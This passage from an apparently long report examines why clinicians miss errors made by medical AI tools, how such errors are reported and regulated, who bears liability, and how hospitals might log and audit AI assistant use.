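Incomplete logs cause a similar difficulty. If the hospital kept only the question and the answer, the investigator has to guess which instructions, documents and earlier messages the assistant also had. A guess that reproduces the error shows one way it could have happened, but another guess might reproduce it equally well.

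## Why do clinicians miss AI errors?

In the abscess case, the patient had told the doctor about the spinal injection, but the doctor still accepted a list of possible diagnoses that left out an abscess. This may be automation bias, or accepting a machine's output with too little checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. It matters in clinics because hospitals usually rely on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes.

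AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is usually right. A doctor who stops reading an AI scribe's notes closely after 200 good ones is complacent, while one who reads an AI assistant's list, has some doubts and accepts it anyway shows automation bias. An investigator would struggle to tell the two apart afterwards because either way the record shows only that the doctor signed.

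### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

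| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong far more often than those of a tool in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The table compares results under wrong advice with results under right advice, so part of the gap exists because the right advice helped.

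Researchers need to know how clinicians perform without AI to tell whether wrong advice is worse than none. In an eye-tracking study from the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice also made them less accurate than they were without it.

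Knowing how LLMs fail might help doctors catch their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the vignettes.

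| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors didn't affect performance on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

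The trial shows that the course did not fully protect these physicians against AI errors. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Evidence that the AI is wrong

A doctor who uses a tool every day might learn from experience when to distrust it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an invented disease and drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

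The drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of patients recovering with it and 20% without it. But the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

By following the labels, the physicians also made them seem accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group received the drug. A physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to notice this, and on average only three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

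In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore zero, but the physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. These facts justify the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, because a doctor can follow a protocol and still notice that it isn't working. In a real clinic, doctors know more about the disease but often get less feedback.

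### What makes errors harder to catch

Checking seems like a waste of time when a tool is usually right. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a doctor spends an average of 50 minutes checking for each error found. If the tool improves and only 2% are wrong, the average rises to 100 minutes. A busy doctor who then checks less is responding to a real drop in how many errors an hour of checking finds, although each remaining error is just as dangerous to the patient.

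Time pressure and heavy workloads make clinicians more likely to rely too much on AI. AHRQ points out that hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may get that benefit only by checking the output less carefully.

Fluent writing can also hide errors. Doctors often judge a colleague's note partly by how well organized and written it is, but an LLM writes equally polished sentences whether or not they are true. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured research summaries persuaded acute care physicians to act on findings that an AI had made up.

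People also defer more when an output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at that part of the film. A doctor checking a list of possible diagnoses has to do much of the reasoning the assistant was supposed to spare them.

Finally, disagreeing with the software can take more work than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the endocrinologist must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and risks liability if the tool turns out to be right. The endocrinologist may therefore accept the flag despite thinking it is probably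 wrong.

### How many errors get through?

Whether an AI error reaches a patient depends on how often the tool errs and how often someone notices:

rate reaching patients = rate of AI error × share of errors not caught

| AI error rate | Errors caught | Errors not caught | Rate reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% | 1.6% |

A hospital that switched from the tool in the top row to the one below it would halve the AI's error rate, but its patients would be no safer. This could happen if clinicians trusted the better tool more and checked it less. But once the tool's error rate falls below 1.6%, fewer errors reach patients than before, even if nobody checks its output.

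Clinicians notice some kinds of AI error far more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 trial that measured this at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents prepared either from standard templates or from a draft by an open-weight LLM running on the hospital's own computers. Doctors reviewed every draft before signing. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

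| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 (18%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 (73%) |

Unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations were equally common in the AI drafts, at about 0.38 of each per document. After review, about 0.07 unsupported additions and 0.28 wrong expansions remained per document, four times as many. A doctor who has just seen the patient will probably notice a claim about something that never happened. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because the reader expects a term there. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either looks normal in a medical document.

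The assessors found no discrepancy in the final records that they considered seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted documents, the rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but a hospital that tracked only edits could overestimate how thoroughly they were checking, because people also edit for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by revising LLM drafts. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Telling the model what to change took less effort than rewriting the text directly, but it introduced errors.

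### Can the clinician be a failsafe?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in The BMJ that this "clinician in the loop" cannot serve as a failsafe. The approach comes from engineering and relies on clinicians to reliably detect the errors of complex software while caring for patients. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they often cannot see how the software reached its conclusion. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also argue that the approach moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

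In a Lancet viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight symbolic. According to the summary in Pakenham-Walsh (2026), *Who's really in the loop?*, they argue that an individual reviewer may not notice harms that fall mainly on particular groups of patients, and that constant human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions for effective review: clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them, and be able to intervene in practice. The doctor in the abscess case was free to reject the assistant's list, but may have had little time to question it and no way to know that the injection was missing from the note.

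The experiments support the BMJ argument, but the discharge trial also gives a reason to keep review. Doctors in that trial caught 24 of the 44 errors in the table (55%). That is far too few for review to serve as a failsafe, but without review all 44 would have remained in the documents.

Other trials also suggest that review improves documents, though less clearly. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians in Kyoto wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Experts who did not know how each document was produced rated AI drafts edited by doctors above documents doctors wrote alone in most respects, and rated unedited AI drafts lowest. The study used a small model, chosen for speed. In a Korean study of emergency discharge notes, reported by JUCM, AI drafts edited by doctors also scored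 higher than manual notes, but the edits slightly lowered the drafts' completeness score, from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5.

That result points to a weakness in the formula above, which includes the AI errors that clinicians miss but omits the correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and clinicians correct 20% of those errors but introduce errors into 1% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is then 1.6% + 0.98%, or about 2.6%, which is worse than the 2% rate without review.

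A 2026 essay in JAMA predicts that AI will increasingly surpass doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions, and argues that having doctors oversee it may make the results worse. Medical Economics reports that the essay cites a review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. One proposed reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after hearing that the machine is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

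In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict the long-standing principle of medical computing that a person with a computer should do better than either alone. It also cautions that many participants in these studies had never used an advanced AI system.

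Clinicians treating real patients do reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. An LLM read their notes and showed a red alert if it judged something to be wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians fully followed 19.5% of these alerts, and the panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases.

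Most of those 716 did not involve accepting bad advice, though some may have. The clinicians fully followed only 195 outputs, and the panel had rated only 82 as anything other than safe. Even if all of those cases were unjustified, that leaves at least 439 in which clinicians wrongly failed to fully follow safe advice.

The full trial of more than 9,000 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days (2.2% with the LLM and 2.0% without). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use of the LLM's advice may have reduced any benefit.

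These findings seriously challenge the idea that human review always makes AI safer, but they don't yet justify removing that review. A vignette includes every fact that matters, whereas in the abscess case only the doctor could have told the assistant about the injection.

Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the JAMA essay's authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology chief executive Neal Khosla, and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. In a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, 99% of physicians said physicians should keep the final say.

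### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch an AI error only if they could have found the right answer themselves, so regular AI use could weaken their review by letting their skills decline. Direct evidence of this decline, often called deskilling, comes mainly from one colonoscopy study, the only one that *Augmentation or erosion?* found.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

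The drop is large enough to matter, and it persisted after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the researchers did not randomise patients. Those who had a colonoscopy without AI after it became available may have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed, or the rate may have been falling already. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had stopped searching as hard, a change they might reverse within days. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline would last, and the result may not apply to other specialties.

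The study also did not test whether these doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. It seems plausible that they had, since an endoscopist who no longer searches the whole screen would be less likely to see a polyp that the software did not mark.

AHRQ raises the concern that doctors who let an ambient scribe write their notes may remember less about their patients, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. If so, doctors would be less likely to notice omissions, the most common kind of error in those notes.

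### Second opinions from people

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general habit of deferring to advice when unsure, which would remain if a colleague replaced the software.

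Two people can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, standard reading by two radiologists without AI found 73.8% of cancers, and the other 26.2% were diagnosed before the next screening. If the two readers missed cancers independently and either could flag one, each would have to miss about 51% for both to miss 26.2% (0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26). More likely, both readers missed many of the same cancers, because some are hard for anyone to see and others were not yet visible. In the trial's other group, radiologists with AI support found 80.5%.

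A second opinion therefore adds most when the second reader tends to make different mistakes from the first and reaches a conclusion separately. Software may well make different mistakes, since it can detect things that people overlook and miss things that they find easy. But the two conclusions are often not separate because, as Vinas and colleagues note, AI tools usually give their recommendation before the clinician has decided. The doctor in the abscess case asked for the assistant's list without first making one, so had nothing to compare it with.

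## Who reports and investigates AI errors?

The hospital in the abscess case can learn from the scribe's omission only if somebody notices it and reports it to someone who can investigate. Hospitals have relied on voluntary reports for decades, but few concern diagnosis, partly because doctors often never learn how a case turned out. Even a doctor who hears about the abscess may find no mention of an injection in the note and conclude that the patient never brought it up.

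Doctors who recognise an error may still not report it. AHRQ lists lack of time, complicated systems and missing feedback as reasons, but doctors also fear blame. A report might reach a manager, a licensing board or a lawyer, and a missed diagnosis seems to reflect on the doctor's ability in a way that a mislabelled blood sample does not.

The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors. A hospital that receives 40 reports a year may be safer than one that receives four, because its staff may be more willing to report errors. Reports can reveal that a kind of error exists, but the hospital has to look for errors itself to measure how often it happens.

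### Just culture

Many hospitals try to reduce the fear of blame through "just culture". James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, argued that staff need to trust that they can safely report honest mistakes and to know which behaviour the organisation considers unacceptable. In the usual version, managers support a person who made an honest error and look for the conditions that contributed to it, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it, and discipline someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. The patient's outcome should not affect which response they choose.

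These categories do not fit software, which has no intentions and does not hide its mistakes out of fear. Calling the scribe's omission an "honest error" would not help anyone prevent the next one. But people built the scribe, bought it and signed its notes, and a hospital can ask the same questions about each of those people. The examples in the table are invented.

| Conduct | Doctor | Hospital | Vendor |
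|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Reads the draft but overlooks the missing injection | Misconfigures the scribe despite careful checks | Overlooks a fault despite thorough testing |
| Unrecognised risk | Skims drafts because the last 200 were good | Leaves doctors no time to review drafts | Tests an update on too few consultations |
| Recklessness | Signs drafts unread after repeated warnings | Ignores several reports of harm | Conceals a fault it knows to be dangerous |

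Investigators often apply a "substitution test", asking whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same. A hospital that still has the recording of a consultation could test an AI scribe in a similar way by running the recording through other scribes. If they all leave out the injection, changing vendor will not help, but if only one does, its vendor has a specific fault to explain. The test would not show whether the vendor had been careless, because that depends on what its staff knew and how they tested the product.

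Just culture also offers employees protection in return for information that nobody else has. This exchange suits a frightened employee better than a company. A vendor may withhold information to protect its sales, and a promise of leniency could remove one of its reasons to correct the fault.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, separates four kinds of accountability that people often confuse: legal liability, the clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations. In the abscess case, a doctor could have met every clinical duty and the hospital could still have failed in its own. In one study the review covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

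### Where an American report can go

A US hospital that suspects an AI error has at least five places to record or report it.

| Channel | What can happen next | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own system | Staff investigate and change how they use the tool | Other hospitals may never hear of it |
| A patient safety organisation | Experts combine reports from many hospitals | Outsiders mostly see anonymised findings |
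| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The regulator can press the maker for a correction or recall | Its authority covers medical devices, not all software |
| The vendor | Engineers examine the logs and correct the software for every customer | The company is investigating its own product |
| ECRI | Independent experts investigate and warn other hospitals | It has no legal power to make a vendor cooperate |

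Patient safety organisations exist largely because fear of blame discourages people from reporting errors. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send them error analyses with strong protection against their use in lawsuits, though the patient's medical record remains available to the court. AHRQ's Common Formats let hospitals describe events in the same way so that these organisations can combine their reports.

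Suppose the doctor in the abscess case reports the error to the hospital. A risk manager would probably file it as a delayed diagnosis, and the report would not show the scribe's role unless the form had a field for AI. The hospital might forward the case to its patient safety organisation and complain to the vendor. FDA rules would require the hospital to report the case only if a medical device might have contributed to a death or serious injury, and those rules exempt doctors' offices.

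Nobody has the job of matching these reports with each other. Five hospitals could each report an omitted injection through a different channel, and each investigator would see only one case.

### ECRI's network and survey

ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, tried to close part of this gap in August 2026 by adding a specific route for AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network. The network has taken free, confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians can report incorrect outputs that reached a patient as well as near misses, which someone caught first. The network also covers tools such as scribes and chatbots that may fall outside the FDA's authority.

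ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which addresses the complaint that reporters never hear back. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation that has more than 8 million reports of all kinds. It advises hospitals to keep using the other required channels.

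At the same time, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Respondents said whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 38 |
| No | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |

Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents encountered scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support in the electronic record and LLM assistants or chatbots (31% each).

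These figures count people rather than AI outputs, so they are not error rates. One respondent may oversee thousands of AI-drafted notes while another oversees none. People who had seen an AI error may also have been more willing to answer. The large "unsure" group may be the most informative result, because many in it would be responsible for investigating an error if someone reported it. Some who answered "no" may also have had errors that nobody noticed, especially omissions.

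### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA's public database of device problems, MAUDE, includes the reports that manufacturers must file about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Researchers searched it for devices that used machine learning, the broad family of methods that includes most current AI. They found 266 events involving 25 devices between January 2015 and October 2021.

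| Where the main problem arose | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing data for the device to process | 218 | 82% |
| Inside the device, mostly errors by the algorithm | 28 | 11% |
| How someone used the device | 18 | 7% |

In 203 of the 218 events that make up the 82%, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical failures. Only 15 involved faulty data, so the 82% does not mean that bad data usually caused the algorithms to give wrong answers. A single mammography machine accounted for 184 of all 266 events, with problems such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Without that machine, algorithm errors would make up about 30% of the events (25 of 82) instead of 9%.

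Patients came to harm in 43 events (16%). In 23 of these, they were exposed to additional X-rays, usually because staff repeated a failed scan. Two reports involved deaths. In one, a heart ultrasound did not show a leaking valve after the user had chosen different settings from the manufacturer's. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, which the manufacturer could not confirm.

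Problems with use were rare but led to harm in 10 of 18 events, compared with 33 of 248 for problems with the device. Harm was about four times as likely when the problem was with use, although the reporting rules may exaggerate the difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody is hurt, but a user's harmless mistake may never be reported.

In five of the use problems, people having a heart attack checked a home heart monitor, which reported a normal rhythm. One of them delayed going to hospital as a result. The device's label said that it detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. That account is accurate but incomplete, because a frightened person could easily take "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and only 14 reports were voluntary.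 Most of the descriptions therefore came from companies with an interest in how readers would interpret them.

The search ended in 2021, before hospitals began using LLM assistants and scribes widely, so its results are better evidence of how the reporting system works than of which AI errors are common now.

### Which tools count as devices

The FDA oversees software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that this definition excludes much of the AI in clinics. A Minnesota Medical Association (2026) task force notes that some decision support is excluded. If a product is not a device, neither its maker nor the hospital has to report its errors to the FDA.

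A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with the kind of medical information doctors normally discuss, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that applies these conditions less strictly. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table shows the likely result for the tools in this report, although it depends on the details of each product.

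| Tool | Likely position | Must the maker report serious problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader that marks pneumonia on an X-ray | Device | Yes |
| Sepsis alert that calls for immediate action | Usually a device | Yes |
| Assistant that suggests diagnoses to doctors and shows its sources | May be exempt | Not if exempt |
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not a device | No |
| Chatbot for patients | Depends on its intended use | Only if it is a device |

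The exemption requires a health professional to review the recommendation, so it does not cover advice to patients. But a chatbot's maker can describe the product as a source of general information. So besides warning the public, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment may have a legal use.

The exemption for doctors' tools assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation is an adequate safeguard. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt this. In the abscess case, even if the assistant had displayed all its sources and reasoning, the doctor would have had no sign from the note that an injection was missing.

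### Duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union's device rules have no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients. An AI assistant that is exempt in the United States could therefore fall under a legal reporting duty in the EU.

Great Britain has its own rules, which it strengthened in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU rules. The table compares the main reporting duties for devices.

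| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules apply from | In force throughout the period of the MAUDE search | 26 May 2021 | 16 June 2025 |
| Maker's usual deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Maker's deadline after a death | Usually 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Duty on hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries | Varies by country | Mostly voluntary under device law |

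The EU and Great Britain also require a report within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. British clinicians and patients can report device problems to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme.

For devices already covered by the EU's medical device rules, the AI Act's incident-reporting duty is limited to breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Injuries remain under the device rules. The Act's reporting duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The original start date was 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

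Whether a scribe's maker has to report an injury may depend on the country. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance, scribes that use generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to be medical devices. The maker of the scribe in the abscess case might therefore have to report the patient's leg weakness in England but not in the United States. In either country, though, the maker first has to learn what happened, usually from a clinician who noticed the omission and contacted the company.

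### The dispute over liability

Fear of a lawsuit can discourage people from reporting an error even where the law requires it, so reporting depends partly on who expects to be held liable. In October 2026 the American Medical Association proposed dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that introduce AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the association's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of how the tools are built and introduced.

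Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's losses or legal costs. For example, a hospital might promise to pay the vendor's costs if a patient sues. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that vendors may resist broadly indemnifying hospitals.

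In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also says that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular tool should be responsible for the harm the tool's errors cause. In one of its examples, which resembles the abscess case, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor has no way to verify what data the system received.

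Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform. But AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk.

Courts have not settled who is liable for AI errors. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

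The EU is shifting liability towards the maker. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will not have to prove that the maker was negligent, but will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. If the maker refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court will be able to presume a defect, which gives companies a reason to keep proper logs.

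### Whom people blame

The public may judge an error differently from the law. In experiments reported in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants who read about patients harmed in hospital held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a human doctor had acted alone. They also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action when AI was involved.

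A second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the research, the AI either did the main task with limited oversight, produced an output that the doctor then reviewed, or contributed to an assessment that the doctor also made independently. Participants blamed the hospital less and were less inclined to complain when the doctor also made an independent assessment.

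These were reactions to written stories, and few people who say they would sue actually do. The business school suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That would be reasonable if doctors made independent assessments. If they mostly accepted the software's output, this description could reduce complaints without making anyone safer, and the hospital would lose one way of learning about errors.

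Other experiments asked people to judge the doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, one against a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain and one against a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest. The results suggest that a radiologist who misses something the AI correctly found may be worse off in court than one who misses it without AI. A later study with mock jurors, reported by Penn State, found that perceived liability also depends on how the AI fits into the radiologist's workflow.

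Following AI advice may offer doctors some protection from malpractice liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* described a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy, and varied whether the AI recommended a standard or an unusual dose and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, which summarises the wider research, mock jurors do not judge doctors more harshly for following AI advice that matches standard care.

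The same summary reports that the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, whereas doctors more often point to developers and institutions. But in *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible, and another 48% said the clinician shared responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. None held the developer solely responsible.

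### How liability could affect reporting

If doctors bear most of the liability, they have the strongest reasons not to report errors. A doctor who reports that the assistant left an abscess off its list also admits accepting that list. A log showing that the software marked a tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark would help an investigator, but the mock-juror results suggest it could also help the patient's lawyer. A hospital might respond by keeping fewer logs, which would make later errors harder to trace.

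A hospital that expects to pay for AI errors has more reason to look for them early, since one faulty setting could injure many patients. It can also require access to logs in the contract. But it may prefer to keep its findings within its own system or a patient safety organisation, where lawyers cannot easily get them. Other hospitals would then learn of the fault late or only in general terms.

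Placing liability on vendors should make doctors and hospitals more willing to report errors, because the reports would no longer count mainly against them. Some reports might then blame the software too readily. Respondents in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, worried that clinicians would start blaming AI for their own mistakes. Vendors would have a strong incentive to correct dangerous faults, but an equally strong incentive to dispute that their software caused an injury, using logs that only their staff can read. An indemnification clause could undo much of the benefit, because a hospital that has agreed to pay the vendor's costs may owe more money if it reports an error.

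Legal protection for every doctor who used an AI tool as intended would remove some of the fear of reporting errors, but it would give doctors no positive reason to report and might weaken their reason to check the tool's output. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. Legislators could similarly protect doctors who report an AI error soon after discovering it, and exclude those who signed the software's output without reading it.

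## How should a hospital monitor an AI assistant?

Legal protection might persuade doctors to report more AI errors, but they can report only the ones they notice. They also rarely comment on ordinary outputs. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 5% of users rate the answers they get from ChatEHR, an LLM assistant that Stanford's hospitals use to answer questions about a patient's record. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot) describes a similar assistant whose users gave less feedback after the pilot ended.

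To find out how often its assistant is wrong, a hospital therefore has to look for errors itself. The usual method in medicine is to use triggers to pick out suspect charts, which reviewers then judge. The same method can work for an assistant if the hospital has kept a record of what the assistant did.

### A log of every use

A patient's chart records the doctor's decision but often not what the software suggested. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format called MedLog, in which every use of a model creates one record with nine fields. The table shows these fields filled in for the assistant in the abscess case.

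| Field | What the record would hold |
|---|---|
| Header | Time and event number, with a link to the scribe's record |
| Model | The assistant's version |
| User | The doctor, and the software that sent the request |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | The question, the instructions and the scribe's note |
| Internal artifacts | Documents the assistant looked up, and its reasoning if available |
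| Outputs | Muscle strain, slipped disc, kidney infection |
| Outcomes | The doctor accepted the list; a scan six days later showed an abscess |
| Feedback | None |

Staff or software can add the outcome once it is known. The link in the header matters because the scribe's mistake led to the assistant's.

Complete records take up space and contain sensitive information. MedLog therefore allows a hospital to keep a short record of every use and collect detailed records only for a random sample, risky cases and the period after a major update. The input, output and the assistant's version are worth keeping for every use, so that staff can rerun a case that goes wrong.

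### Choosing and reviewing cases

Triggers for an assistant can draw on the log as well as on the patient's later care. A hospital might flag a visit if:

- the patient makes an unplanned return within 14 days
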